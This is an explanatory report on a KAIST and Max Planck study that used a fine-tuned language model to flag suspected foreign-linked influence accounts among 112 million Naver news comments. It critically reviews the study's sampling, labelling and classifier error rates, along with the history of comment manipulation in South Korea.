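# The KAIST study of suspected foreign influence in 112 million South Korean news comments

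## What was announced, and how Naver's comment sections work

On 12 August 2026, KAIST (the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, in Daejeon) announced an artificial intelligence system that searches online news comments for signs of foreign-linked opinion manipulation. Researchers from KAIST and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany, had run the system on nearly twenty years of comments from Naver, South Korea's dominant news portal. It flagged 23,998 accounts suspected of taking part in influence operations aimed at South Korean readers.

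Jaehong Kim, a doctoral student at KAIST, and Hyeonseung Kim, a master's student, led the work as co-first authors. They worked with Jiseon Kim, another KAIST doctoral student, and four senior researchers: Wonjae Lee and Alice Oh of KAIST, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute, and Meeyoung Cha, who works at both. *Cross-National Information Attacks* came out as a preprint in June 2026 and appeared in August in the proceedings of the 35th USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference on computer security, held in Baltimore. A Korean corporate foundation and two public research funders paid for the project.

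The collection contains 112,658,554 comments, which 4,047,831 accounts posted between April 2006 and March 2025. KAIST's headline, about detecting manipulation "in 110 Million News Comments", gives the number of comments the team searched, not the number of manipulative ones. The 23,998 flagged accounts, about 0.6% of the total, wrote about 14.7 million of the comments, and the model classed less than a third of those as suspect.

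Kim and colleagues describe the flagged accounts as "algorithmic predictions rather than independently verified state actors" and use the word "suspected" throughout. They keep full usernames out of their public data because a wrong label could damage an innocent person's reputation. They also leave the suspected country of origin unnamed, referring only to a "major neighboring state". The Korea Times reporter Nam (2026), in *KAIST study flags 24,000 online accounts suspected of foreign-linked influence*, relayed the team's caution that the findings do not necessarily mean that foreign governments or organisations ran the accounts. KAIST added in its announcement that moderators should use the system to support expert review and should not block accounts based on its output alone.

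### Comments on Naver News

Naver is a search engine and portal that hosts other publishers' journalism. Readers who select a headline usually stay on Naver to read the full article and comment beneath it, according to *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025), a study of 13 years of Naver comments. They can therefore use one Naver account to comment on articles from many publishers (141 outlets in the study's data), and much of the country's public argument about the news takes place in one comment system.

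Kim and colleagues call Naver the primary news source of 63% of South Korean adults, citing surveys by the Korea Press Foundation and the Reuters Institute at Oxford, but "primary" may be too strong. On its *South Korea* page, the Reuters Institute says its figures for news brands are the share of respondents who used a brand at least once in the past week, and warns against reading them as market shares. In the Press Foundation's survey of 6,000 adults, reported by Digital Today (2026), 66.5% had used news on any portal in the past week, down from a peak of 79.2% in 2021. It would be odd if nearly all of those people had Naver as their main source. A safer reading is that around six in ten adults see news on Naver in a given week, and that the share was higher a few years ago.

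Far fewer people write comments than read them, and a small group of commenters writes a large share. Kim and Noh counted 260 million comments by 6.2 million users under the most-read articles from 2008 to 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50% of all comments, while the least active half wrote 15%. The imbalance was greatest in political news and rose during presidential elections, and the most active commenters were also the most likely to post hostile material. This makes manipulators harder to identify, because an account that posts constantly and angrily, and more often around elections, could belong to an influence operation or to an ordinary Naver enthusiast.

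Readers can mark each comment with a like or a dislike, and for much of the period those votes helped to decide which comments other people saw. Kim and colleagues describe the ranking in terms of a like ratio:

like ratio = likes ÷ (likes + dislikes)

A comment with 90 likes and 10 dislikes has a ratio of 90/100, or 0.90. One with 300 likes and 200 dislikes has a ratio of 300/500, or 0.60, so it ranks lower in the thread even though more people liked it. The formula favours comments that few readers object to, regardless of how many people vote. A comment with one like and no dislikes scores 1.0, the same as one with a thousand likes and no dislikes. The ratio is undefined for comments with no votes, so Kim and colleagues set it to zero, reasoning that such comments sit unseen at the bottom.

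Other accounts of Naver's ranking differ from this one. Jeong, Kang and Moon (2020), in *Identifying and Quantifying Coordinated Manipulation of Upvotes and Downvotes*, studied six years of comments on a leading South Korean portal, using a method meant for sites that sort by likes minus dislikes. That rule would put the second comment in the example first, by 100 to 80. Asia Economy's *Naver Takes Action on 'Jwapo Jikgi'... Comment System Improvements Starting in May* reported that the default order in March 2025 was by number of likes, which also puts the second comment first, by 300 to 90. The order has also changed over time. According to *Does rule change cause activity change?*, a study of Naver's comment policy, the company switched from most reactions first to newest first after an opinion-rigging scandal in 2018. Publishers can also choose the sorting options for their own articles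 or offer no comments. A high like ratio shows that most readers who voted on a comment approved of it, but it is therefore a rougher guide to where the comment appeared on the page on a particular day.

Naver also lets users follow individual commenters, which gives comments a second way to be seen. Up to 100 comments by people a reader follows get priority on the article page, newest first, and the same comments appear in a separate feed. An account can follow thousands of strangers who never follow it back. Users can block others from following them, replying to them or upvoting their comments. An organised group could use follows to show its comments to a regular audience without needing upvotes. The KAIST team used the record of who follows whom in its search.

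Naver requires an account to pass identity verification before commenting and limits it to three comments per article, according to Design Compass' *Naver suspends comments on political articles during election season* (2026), which described these as existing rules. Anyone who wants to fill a thread therefore needs many accounts. Since March 2020, Naver has also shown every commenter's full history to the public, as Lee reported in *Naver to Fully Disclose News Comment History Starting from the 19th*. Comments that users have deleted do not appear in it, so anyone who collects the histories later will miss them.

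Naver had largely dropped vote-ranked comments by the time KAIST announced the study. On 29 April 2025, a month after the study's data end, it began alerting publishers to sudden surges of likes or dislikes (Asia Economy, *Naver to Implement Measures Against News Comment Manipulation from April 29*). That September it limited sorting to chronological order (Asia Economy, *Naver to Introduce "Malicious Comment Index"*). In March 2026 it removed comments from beneath articles on politics and elections until the local elections of 3 June, leaving readers a separate page that showed the newest comments first. In April it began closing comments on any article that drew too many abusive ones (Asia Economy, *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments*, 2026).

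### Influence operations, trolls and coordination

An influence operation is organised, concealed activity meant to shift opinion in a target population. KAIST's announcement defines it more loosely, as the organised and repeated posting of content to push public opinion in a desired direction. Because this definition doesn't require concealment, it also covers a good deal of ordinary politics, such as a party openly asking its members to defend its candidate in the comments.

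Kim and colleagues use "troll" for accounts that work, or seem to work, in a foreign state's interest, not in the everyday sense of someone who posts to provoke. Their "known trolls" are 70 Naver accounts that the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean think tank, publicly listed as foreign actors in 2024. Their "model-detected trolls" are the 23,998 accounts that their own system flagged. To avoid presuming a motive that no model can observe, this report calls the first group "known accounts", the second "suspected accounts", and the roughly four million others in the data "ordinary accounts".

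Coordination means that accounts act together towards a shared end. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* that accounts that each look plausible alone can jointly distort ratings, rankings and engagement. A single account's comments, however suspicious, cannot show coordination, so investigators have to compare accounts and look for signs such as identical text, simultaneous bursts of votes or the same hours of activity. Even these signs can mislead, since thousands of unconnected people will comment within the same hour when a president is impeached.

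Foreign origin is also separate from coordination. A Korean emigrant might post sincere, furious comments from abroad without coordinating with anyone, while a domestic party's supporters who gather in a chat room to vote down hostile comments are coordinated but not foreign. The abstract of the KAIST paper describes the suspected accounts as exhibiting "behavior consistent with coordinated manipulation". This is a modest claim, because the same behaviour can be consistent with several explanations.

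### How to judge a classifier

The KAIST system is built from classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. People label a set of examples, called training data (this message is spam, that one is not), and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as it can, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The developers then try the program on test data, which are labelled examples that were not in the training data, because a program can do well on its training data by memorising it. A test score is a good guide to later performance only if the later material resembles the test data.

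Most classifiers produce a probability, and the developers choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. There are two ways to be wrong. A false positive is an alarm about an innocent item, and a false negative is a target that the program missed. Lowering the threshold catches more targets and accuses more innocents. Four measures describe the result:

- The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the program wrongly flags.
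- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are targets.
- Recall is the share of all targets that the program finds.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high.

When a classifier has several categories, researchers often calculate F1 for each and take the unweighted average, called macro F1. Kim and Noh's best model for recognising hostile language in Korean reached a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.87, which is respectable for slangy text.

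The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the program wrongly flags, while precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets. The two are easy to confuse, and doing so leads to serious mistakes. When targets are rare, the false positive rate can look excellent even though precision is very poor.

A hypothetical detector finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. Its developers test it on 100 targets and 100 other items. It finds 95 of the targets and raises 2 false alarms, so 95 of its 97 alarms are correct. They then run it unchanged on 100,000 items, of which only 100 are targets. It again finds 95, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900 items, or 1,998, so only 95 of its 2,093 alarms are correct.

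| | Test set, half targets | Large population, 1 target in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 | 100,000 |
| Targets found | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 98% | 4.5% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

In the large population, the detector classifies 98% of items correctly, but more than 95% of its alarms are false. Only the rarity of its targets differs between the two columns. A score from a balanced test set is therefore not enough to judge how far to trust an alarm in the field. That requires either sound estimates of how common the targets are and of the error rates in that population, or a random sample of alarms checked by people who have an independent way of knowing the truth.

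## Comment manipulation in South Korea before the study, 2012 to 2024

South Korea's first major scandal over online comments concerned its own intelligence service. On 11 December 2012, eight days before a presidential election, police and election officials went to a studio flat in Seoul after the opposition party alleged that an employee of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) was posting comments there against its candidate, Moon Jae-in. Party members kept watch outside for two days, fearing she would destroy evidence. Kim Dong-ho (2012) reported in *국정원 직원, 오피스텔서 文 비방댓글을?* that the employee, who said she was innocent, then gave the police a laptop and a desktop computer but refused to hand over her phone or any removable storage. The police expected their analysis to take at least a week, so voters were unlikely to have an answer before polling day.

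Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, described the case against former NIS director Won Sei-hoon in its 2018 report on internet freedom in South Korea. Prosecutors indicted him in 2013 for authorising agents to post thousands of comments and 1.2 million tweets that painted opposition politicians as North Korea sympathisers. Won admitted that the agency had answered North Korean propaganda in online forums but denied any political motive. In August 2017 the High Court sentenced him to four years in prison for election interference, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in April 2018. An internal NIS inquiry also found in 2017 that agents and hired civilians had spread pro-government opinions and suppressed opposing ones, although the law forbids the agency to interfere in domestic politics.

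The military also ran a campaign. In 2013 the Defence Ministry said that some members of its cyber command, a unit set up to counter psychological warfare, had posted improper political content without their commanders' knowledge. A later ministry investigation found instead that the defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, had used the unit for smear campaigns against opposition candidates. According to Freedom House, investigators also learned that the unit had tracked citizens who criticised the president online and had secretly run a news site called Point News from 2012 to 2015, at a cost of 342 million won (about $308,000).

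Besides the comments, investigators in these cases had computers, budgets and the agencies' own findings about who had given the orders. The comments alone would have proved little, because an accusation that a politician sympathises with North Korea reads the same whether an agent or a conservative pensioner wrote it.

### The Druking case

The second domestic scandal took place on Naver and involved votes more than comments. Kim Dong-won, a blogger who wrote as "Druking", led a group of political enthusiasts who used a macro, a program that repeats clicks automatically, to like and dislike news comments. With enough accounts, the group could choose which comments appeared at the top of a thread without writing any of them.

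The group was discovered in early 2018, after a suspicious surge of likes for comments that attacked Moon Jae-in's government over a joint Korean women's ice hockey team at the Winter Olympics. Moon's own party was among those that asked for an investigation, and the police then found that Kim Dong-won and his associates were members. Anyone trying to identify the group from the comments it promoted would have suspected the government's opponents.

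The courts sent Kim Dong-won to prison and also convicted Kim Kyoung-soo, a close ally of Moon's. *Disinformation is spreading beyond the realm of spycraft* (Kwon, 2021) notes that Kim Kyoung-soo became governor of South Gyeongsang Province in 2018, before his conviction for opinion rigging. In July 2021 the Supreme Court upheld his two-year sentence for conspiring with the group, and he lost his office. The courts convicted him of obstruction of business by computer but acquitted him of a separate charge under election law. Naver was the legal victim because the false clicks had distorted its ranking.

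That reasoning leaves much organised voting outside the criminal law. In 2025 another controversy involved a right-wing history education group whose members posted comments together. Hankook Ilbo's *From the National Intelligence Service and Druking to Livac School* (2025) listed it among cases going back to 2002. In the law firm Daeryun Law's reprint of the article, a Naver official doubted that many people clicking "recommend" from their own accounts amounted to obstruction of business. According to the article, the legality of the group's conduct would probably depend on payment and organisation, neither of which is visible in a comment thread.

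Kwon concluded from the South Korean cases that disinformation had become a market in which clients hire contractors, who pay workers. A foreign government could hire contractors too, and the person writing the comments might then be a Korean in Korea, writing fluent Korean from a Korean internet address.

### Finding false votes from outside the company

A Naver thread shows how many accounts liked or disliked a comment, but not which ones. Naver can link votes to accounts through its own records, but outside researchers have to infer coordination from the vote counts. Jeong, Kang and Moon tried to do this in 2020, assuming that comments were ranked by likes minus dislikes.

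Under that rule, a group can raise its preferred comment and lower a rival at the same time. Suppose the top comment has 300 likes and 100 dislikes, for a score of 200, and the group's preferred comment has 120 likes and 20 dislikes, for a score of 100. Each member who likes the second comment and dislikes the first narrows the gap by two points, so 51 accounts can reverse the order. In a thread with thousands of readers, 51 extra likes on one comment would hardly stand out, but 51 extra dislikes on its rival might.

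This kind of detector therefore needs both vote counts for all the prominent comments in a thread, including those that later lost their places. Ideally, it would also have the time of each vote. If one comment collects 500 likes steadily from the morning and another collects 500 within three minutes, a researcher who downloads the page at midnight will see the same figure for both. Even with vote times, a detector cannot distinguish a macro from a few hundred real supporters who have just received a link in a chat room, and it cannot determine voters' nationality from their votes.

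### Naver's figures of April 2020

By early 2020, members of several online communities were alleging that Chinese users were steering opinion on Korean portals. Seoul prosecutors opened an investigation in 2020 into claims that Chinese agents had manipulated online communities and portal comments, according to Klingner (2024) in *South Korea Must Counter Chinese Influence Operations*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation in Washington. Klingner reports no charges from the investigation.

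Naver responded on 14 April, the day before a parliamentary election, with statistics on where its comments came from. Bu reported in *Naver "Overseas Comment Contribution Minimal"... Refuting Public Opinion Manipulation Allegations* that 97.4% of the previous day's 449,816 comments came from within South Korea and 2.6% from abroad. The United States accounted for 0.56% (about 2,520 comments), China for 0.41% (about 1,840) and Japan for 0.29%.

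A manipulator would have reason to hide their location with a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN), which passes a user's traffic through another computer, so that a person in Shenyang can appear to be in Seoul. Naver replied that an additional internal analysis had found such cases to be minimal, but it gave no figure and did not explain how it recognised disguised connections. The company was also defending its own service against an embarrassing charge. Its statement still has some value because only Naver had the connection records, but nobody outside the company could test it.

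Naver also said it would continue to bar unverified users from commenting after the election campaign, during which election law required the restriction. Verification confirms that the person using an account is its registered owner, without showing readers a name. The company said keeping the restriction would change little because more than 96% of commenters already used verified accounts.

Verification makes it harder to create hundreds of accounts for imaginary people, but the members of a group like Druking's could pass it easily. It also doesn't establish a user's nationality or motive, or prevent a verified user from lending or selling an account.

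The location figures show that large numbers of people were not openly commenting from China, at least on that day, which is evidence against the simplest version of the allegation. They don't rule out a smaller operation, because 1,840 comments would be noticeable if they were all on a few political articles. They also leave out votes, which were the means of manipulation in the Druking case.

### Suspicion of China grows in 2023

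The issue resurfaced when South Korea played China in the football quarterfinals of the Asian Games on 1 October 2023. Daum, Naver's smaller rival, offered a feature that let users cheer for a team with a click, but suspended it because the results looked so odd. Jung (2023), in *Ruling party vows to investigate China's alleged influence operations*, reported that the governing People Power Party suspected a Chinese attempt to influence opinion and promised a bill against foreign manipulation. Klingner writes that the communications regulator found that foreign agents had used VPNs to pass as Korean residents and post large numbers of pro-China comments. Jung, however, describes a cheering poll, and false clicks are much easier to produce than comments. The episode showed that a Korean portal's counters could be abused, but a lopsided football poll is weak evidence of a campaign to change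 political opinion.

The NIS presented a stronger case the following month. On 13 November it identified 38 websites that posed as South Korean news outlets, with names such as Seoul Press and Busan Online, and traced them to Chinese companies. According to *Media Watch*, a report by Radio Free Asia's fact-checking unit, the sites copied real news without permission, falsely claimed membership of a Korean press association and mixed in articles favourable to China and critical of the United States. The NIS named the public relations firms Haimai and Haixun and a service called World Newswire, although a company's involvement does not prove that a government commissioned the work. The agency judged the sites' influence to be minimal, mainly because of how Korean portals select news.

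### The Gachon University study, December 2023

On 21 December 2023, Yoon Min-woo, a professor of police and security studies at Gachon University, announced that his team had found suspected Chinese accounts in Naver's comment sections. NTD's *CCP Develops Disinformation Campaign to Interfere in South Korea's Election* (2023) credits the newspaper Hankook Ilbo with the original report. NTD, a broadcaster strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, presents the party's responsibility as settled. The entertainment site allkpop also covered the announcement.

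Yoon's team had used a program to collect comments under articles about China and diplomacy from September to November 2023. The team picked out more than 50 accounts, which had written about 30,000 comments. It looked for usernames with Chinese sounds or grammar, recurring spelling mistakes, stray Chinese words and references to a theory about the origin of COVID-19. It also noted that the accounts tended to follow one another. NTD also lists profile pictures of the Chinese flag, Chinese leaders or military symbols among the traits. The researchers compared these traits with those that the US State Department and the European Union's diplomatic service had used to track foreign disinformation.

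One account, which allkpop lists as "toas****" with 12,089 comments, claimed that a royal palace in Seoul was part of Chinese civilisation and called the Korean independence hero Ahn Jung-geun a murderer. If it posted all its comments within the three months, it averaged about 130 a day and wrote some 40% of the total. Other accounts insulted women or people from particular regions. Such insults are much weaker evidence of foreign origin, because Korean commenters wrote many of them without outside help.

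The team's criteria are reasonable for finding people with a Chinese background or Chinese sympathies, but not for establishing whether those people work for anyone. South Korea has a large population of Chinese residents, including ethnic Koreans from China, and some of them presumably read the news and get angry about it. They might make the same mistakes in Korean, choose a Chinese username and follow people who agree with them. Starting with articles about China also made the team more likely to find these readers. No comparison group of ordinary Chinese residents appears in the press accounts, though one would have shown how often the criteria flag innocent people.

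Both outlets also report that the team was not certain the accounts had any link to the Chinese authorities, which is at odds with their headlines. The team said that finding out would require internet addresses and user information from the platforms. It still found the pattern hard to explain as the work of ordinary people, and allkpop quotes Yoon as saying that China was "actively engaging in influence campaigns". Thirty thousand comments in three months is about 330 a day, or less than 0.1 per cent of the number Naver received on that day in April 2020. The activity was small on the team's own figures, though the team may have found only part of a larger group.

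### The study of competing industries, September 2024

In April 2024, Microsoft described a clearer case of foreign manipulation aimed at South Korea, although it did not involve Naver comments. An operation Microsoft calls Storm-1376 had spread hundreds of Korean posts about Japan's release of wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant across several websites, including the blogging services Tistory and Velog. The RAND researcher Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026) notes in *Implications of Chinese Influence Operations for South Korea and the US-ROK Alliance* that investigators have tied the operation to China's Ministry of Public Security. Microsoft had followed the operation across countries and platforms, so it had much more to compare than the comments on one site.

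Another study of news comments appeared in September, by Kim Eun-young, a professor of police administration at Catholic Kwandong University, and Hong Suk-hoon, a professor of international studies at Changwon National University. It covered articles between July 2023 and August 2024 about industries in which Korean and Chinese companies compete, such as electric cars, batteries, chips and smartphones. The professors found 77 suspected Chinese accounts on Naver and 239 on YouTube, according to the Korea Times article *Research accuses suspected China accounts of manipulating online opinion on Korean industries*. The YouTube accounts posted as many as 2,698 comments on a single news item.

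The Asia Business Daily's *The Trend is Chinese Cars, Who Buys Korean Ones?* lists the criteria, which came from earlier research abroad: phrases that looked like translations from Chinese, Chinese features in usernames and profiles, and repeated comments by the same account. These overlap heavily with Yoon's and have the same weakness. One quoted commenter asked who would buy a Hyundai or Kia now that Chinese cars have improved, which a Korean driver unhappy with a Hyundai could easily have written.

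Kim and Hong went further than Yoon in arguing for coordination. They reported that the Naver accounts formed two groups, in which a few central participants seemed to direct the others towards particular articles. The accounts also consistently used derogatory terms and repeated themes from Chinese state television. The grouping suggests coordination, but the researchers had selected accounts that commented on the same few industries, and such accounts will comment on the same articles whether or not anyone directs them. Showing direction would require evidence that the same accounts repeatedly appeared together, more often than other readers with the same interests did. The press reports include no such comparison.

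Kim also told the Yonhap news agency that the sample of 70, though very small, followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, which would not happen if individuals were commenting at random. As reported, this argument is hard to accept, because bell curves often arise when many independent influences add up and so are not a sign of central control. A better argument may be that activity among ordinary Naver commenters is extremely uneven, as Kim and Noh found, so a group of accounts with similar workloads would look unusual. But the researchers had chosen accounts partly for their repeated comments, which removes occasional users and makes the remaining accounts more alike.

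The two professors thought they had found only a very small part of the Chinese accounts on Naver, and they urged the government to prepare for what they called cognitive warfare. On 1 September, the National Security Office and 14 ministries and agencies had already announced a plan against influence operations. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Autonomous Regulation of Portals and Platforms*, the plan relied on self-regulation by companies such as Naver and YouTube. *Time to counter an army of Chinese trolls*, a newspaper column carried by Daum, cited the professors' findings and described South Korea as one of China's main targets for influence.

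Beauchamp-Mustafaga considers China's intentions towards South Korea worrying, but in a February 2026 review of the evidence he concluded that Chinese activity had so far been limited in scale and effect. He cited press reports of both the 2023 and the 2024 findings. He also noted that the subject had become politically charged. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and justified it partly by alleging Chinese interference in that April's election, an allegation that both China and the United States rejected.

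### The INSS list of 70 accounts

In the same year, the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) published the list that the KAIST team used as its starting point, in a document called *Current state of foreign influence operations*. INSS is the research arm of the NIS, whose former director had gone to prison over the agency's own comment campaign.

Because of that history, the list needs evidence that outsiders can examine. It may still be right, since an institute close to the intelligence service may know things that university researchers cannot find out, and tracking foreign influence is part of the service's proper work. Shin So-hyun (2024), in *한국의 디지털 민주주의 수호를 위한 제언*, a paper for the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul, argues that South Korea has fallen behind the United States and the European Union in preparing for foreign influence, and mentions the scandal over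 the NIS and the cyber command in discussing this.

Kim and colleagues write that INSS identified 70 foreign-actor accounts in Naver's comment sections. Their only explanation of the selection is that these accounts "persistently promoted narratives aligned with specific foreign interests". This describes what the accounts wrote, and would fit a paid agent, a patriotic student from abroad or a Korean with unpopular views about foreign policy. They do not explain how INSS chose the 70, how many other accounts it considered and rejected, or how it concluded from the comments' content that foreign actors had written them.

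The paper calls the accounts a "verified seed set" and a "gold set", the usual machine-learning term for examples whose labels researchers treat as correct. Its description of the data names only INSS as a verifier and mentions no comparison with Naver's login records. Those records would provide the most direct test, since they could show whether several of the accounts shared a device or whether their owners were hiding behind VPNs, though they might not reveal who, if anyone, was paying the owners.

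Kim and colleagues added evidence of their own by collecting everything the 70 accounts had posted. They found an average of 5,091 comments per account, which they took as a sign of sustained effort and possibly of automation. The average shows that these were committed commenters, but it is weaker evidence of automation, because someone who posted 1.4 comments a day would reach the same total in ten years. Each account's age and posting times would make the figure more informative.

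It is also unclear how many accounts on the INSS list appeared on the earlier ones. Yoon had more than 50 accounts, and Kim and Hong had 77. Kim also mentioned a sample of 70 to Yonhap, the same number as on the INSS list, though this may be a coincidence. Readers cannot compare the accounts because the newspapers masked the usernames, as the KAIST team does in its public data. If the lists share many accounts, the three announcements rest on much the same evidence. Even if they share few, they do not independently confirm one another, because the two university teams relied on similar language and profile clues, and INSS may have done so too.

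## Gathering the comments and labelling them one by one

The KAIST team started from the 70 known accounts and collected all 356,378 comments they had posted, which appeared under 262,875 articles. The team then collected 16,085,636 comments by all 3,703 accounts that followed the known accounts or were followed by them. It also collected every comment under the 262,875 articles, a total of 97,765,429 comments by 4,046,948 accounts. Removing duplicates left a candidate pool of 112.7 million comments. All but 883 of the roughly four million accounts in the pool had commented under those articles.

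Commenting on the same article is weak evidence that two accounts are connected. The known accounts left 356,378 comments on 262,875 articles, an average of 1.4 per article. Each article had at least one of these comments, which leaves only 93,503 others, so at least 169,372 articles (64%) had exactly one comment from the group. An ordinary reader could enter the pool by commenting once on one of those articles. The articles had an average of 372 comments each, so the reader and the known account may never have noticed each other.

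These figures count slightly against the idea that the known accounts worked as a team. A team trying to dominate a thread would send several members to the same article, but the known accounts did not do this on most articles. They could have split up to cover more of the news, and some of their comments may have disappeared before the researchers collected them.

### How the sampling affects later comparisons

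The pool covers a large part of Naver's commenting public, but it is not a random sample. About 87% of its comments come from articles on which at least one known account had also commented, so the pool probably overrepresents subjects that interested those accounts. Accounts with follow links to the known accounts posted the rest elsewhere on Naver. The study flags 0.6% of the accounts in this pool, and the share among all Naver commenters could be different.

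The sampling also affects the timing of comments in the pool. If the known accounts were busy in a particular week, the team collected more articles from that week, along with all the ordinary comments under them. Ordinary activity in the pool therefore tends to rise and fall with that of the known accounts, even if it did not across Naver. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare the timing of the groups. The sampling also makes long-term trends harder to interpret, because the number of comments in the pool from 2010 or 2018 depends partly on how active 70 accounts from a 2024 list were in those years.

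Some accounts are also much better documented than others. The 3,703 accounts with follow links to the known accounts average 4,344 comments each, apparently their full histories. Accounts collected through the articles average 24 comments, all from the selected articles, so someone who writes mostly about baseball might appear in the data only through one angry comment about a president.

The starting list may have influenced what the team found. Jaehong Kim, one of the first authors, told the news site ZDNet Korea that the INSS list consisted of foreign-linked accounts that condemned South Korea, and that most of them belonged to the major neighbouring state. If INSS chose accounts partly because they condemned South Korea, a search for similar accounts will tend to find more condemnation. An operation whose accounts quietly praised a foreign government or posed as moderate Koreans would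 be harder to find this way.

### Three questions about each comment

Kim and colleagues had people, and later a model, answer three questions about each comment.

The first is whether the author is probably of foreign origin. The team took this from NATO work on "cognitive warfare", which treats public opinion as a weapon that outside powers use against a country. The researchers reasoned that if the attacker must be outside the country, they had to begin with where the author came from. The evidence can include the region the author writes from, the username, the grammar, and expressions typical of a particular culture. The researchers call a positive answer "foreign state-suspected", although none of this evidence concerns a state.

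The second question is whether the comment expresses a moral emotion. Anger, disgust and contempt towards others count as condemnation, while admiration and elevation (feeling uplifted by seeing someone act well) count as praise. An accusation that a phone maker cheats the public would qualify, unlike a complaint that its phone is too expensive. Kim and colleagues chose these emotions because earlier research had linked them to online polarisation, with condemnation setting one group against another and praise strengthening loyalty within a group.

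The third question is which country the emotion concerns. The choices are South Korea, the major neighbouring state, its partners (such as Russia), its rivals (such as the United States and Japan) and "unknown". One comment can express both emotions and have several targets.

If the first answer is yes, the emotion and the target together determine whether the comment is a "troll comment":

| Target | Condemnation | Praise |
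|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Troll comment | Not a troll comment |
| A rival of the major neighbouring state | Troll comment | Not a troll comment |
| The major neighbouring state | Not a troll comment | Troll comment |
| A partner of the major neighbouring state | Not a troll comment | Troll comment |
| Unknown | Not a troll comment | Not a troll comment |

The rule is based on what a propagandist for the neighbouring state might want to write, but "condemning Korea" is a very broad category. It covers moral emotion towards the country's leaders, citizens and social or political issues, so it includes calling the president a liar. Koreans of every party post many such remarks on Naver's politics pages. If a pensioner in Busan and a student in Beijing both call the president a liar in the same words, only the foreign-origin label separates the ordinary comment from the troll comment.

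### A comment about a former Girls' Generation member

The paper illustrates the scheme with a comment under an article about Jessica, a former member of the K-pop group Girls' Generation. In the article, her representatives responded to a rumour about her appearing on an entertainment programme in the major neighbouring state as a member of one of its ethnic minorities.

The commenter, whose masked username begins with "zhanlie", claims to belong to an ethnic minority of that state and to live in Japan. The commenter boasts that this minority has the highest graduation rate and personal income of the country's 56 ethnic groups, and calls the country the second largest in the world. The commenter adds that Jessica has no need to belong to the minority, but that belonging to it would still be a hundred times better than being a Korean who listens only to Americans and has no future. The state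 is easy to identify despite the anonymisation, because China officially recognises 56 ethnic groups.

For the first question, there is plenty of evidence of foreign origin. The commenter openly claims it, the username looks like romanised Chinese, and a field called "Writing Region List" contains both South Korea and the major neighbouring state. For the second, the remark about Koreans with no future is condemnation, and the boasts about the other country are praise. For the third, the targets are South Korea and the major neighbouring state. Either condemnation of South Korea or praise of the neighbouring state would be enough to make this a troll comment, and the model detected both.

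The labels follow the rule correctly, but the comment is poor evidence of an influence operation. Someone posing as a Korean voter is unlikely to start by announcing a foreign nationality. The commenter also claims to belong to the ethnic minority the article was about, which is an obvious reason for a private person to reply. The comment is rude, nationalistic and probably foreign, but the scheme has no question about whether anyone organised it or tried to hide its origin.

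### Labelling by people

The team selected 1,500 comments for people to label, 825 by known accounts and 675 by other people who had commented on the same articles. It used an existing emotion classifier to ensure that each group contained at least 100 condemning and 100 praising comments, then chose the rest at random. Three of the authors did the labelling, partly to spare outside workers the hostile material. They saw each comment with its username, writing region and article headline, and highlighted the words that supported each label.

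The team kept the 1,452 comments for which a majority agreed on both the labels and the highlighted words. It used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.8 or more is high enough for firm conclusions, and one below about 0.67 is doubtful.

The annotators' agreement on foreign origin was 0.994, which is very high for a judgement about anonymous commenters. Kim and colleagues explain that metadata such as the writing region gave the annotators explicit clues. Three people who read the same region field will usually give the same answer, so the figure shows that they applied the criterion consistently, but not that the criterion identifies people who work for a foreign state.

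Agreement was only 0.512 on moral emotion, 0.625 on the targets of condemnation and 0.706 on the targets of praise. Near-perfect agreement on origin raised agreement on the final troll label to 0.813, because annotators who agree that a comment is domestic must also agree that it is not a troll comment, even if they disagree about its emotion.

### Training a large model and then a small one

Three people could not label 112 million comments, so the team trained a language model to imitate their judgements. It set aside 1,000 of the 1,452 comments for testing and 52 for checking progress, leaving up to 400 for training. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a large model from OpenAI. Fine-tuning changes a model's internal numbers by training it further on new examples, whereas putting a few examples in a prompt does not change them.

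Kim and colleagues tried 100, 200, 300 and 400 training examples. Adding more examples of the same kind evidently made little difference. The average F1 across all the tasks was highest with 300 examples, at 0.7206, compared with 0.7178 with 100 and 0.7143 with 400.

Using GPT-4.1 on the whole pool would still have been too expensive. Wonjae Lee told ZDNet Korea that sending every comment to ChatGPT would take an enormous amount of time and money. The team therefore used distillation, in which a large model labels many examples and a much smaller one learns to reproduce its answers. The smaller model only has to label comments, so it doesn't need the large one's general knowledge.

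Because troll comments were "relatively rare", a random selection would have contained too few for GPT-4.1 to label. The researchers therefore trained a simple pilot classifier on the 1,452 human-labelled comments and ran it on the pool. They took 40,000 comments that it classed as troll comments and 10,000 that it did not. GPT-4.1 labelled all 50,000, and the team discarded 255 because the marked words didn't match the text properly, leaving 49,745.

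GPT-4.1 classed 17,751 of these as troll comments. Even if all of them were among the 40,000 that the pilot classifier had flagged, GPT-4.1 confirmed fewer than half of the flagged comments. The pilot classifier was trained on a small set rich in comments by known accounts, and it apparently produced many false positives in the wider pool. Filtering its results through GPT-4.1 was a sensible precaution, although GPT-4.1 had itself learned from 300 comments from the same set.

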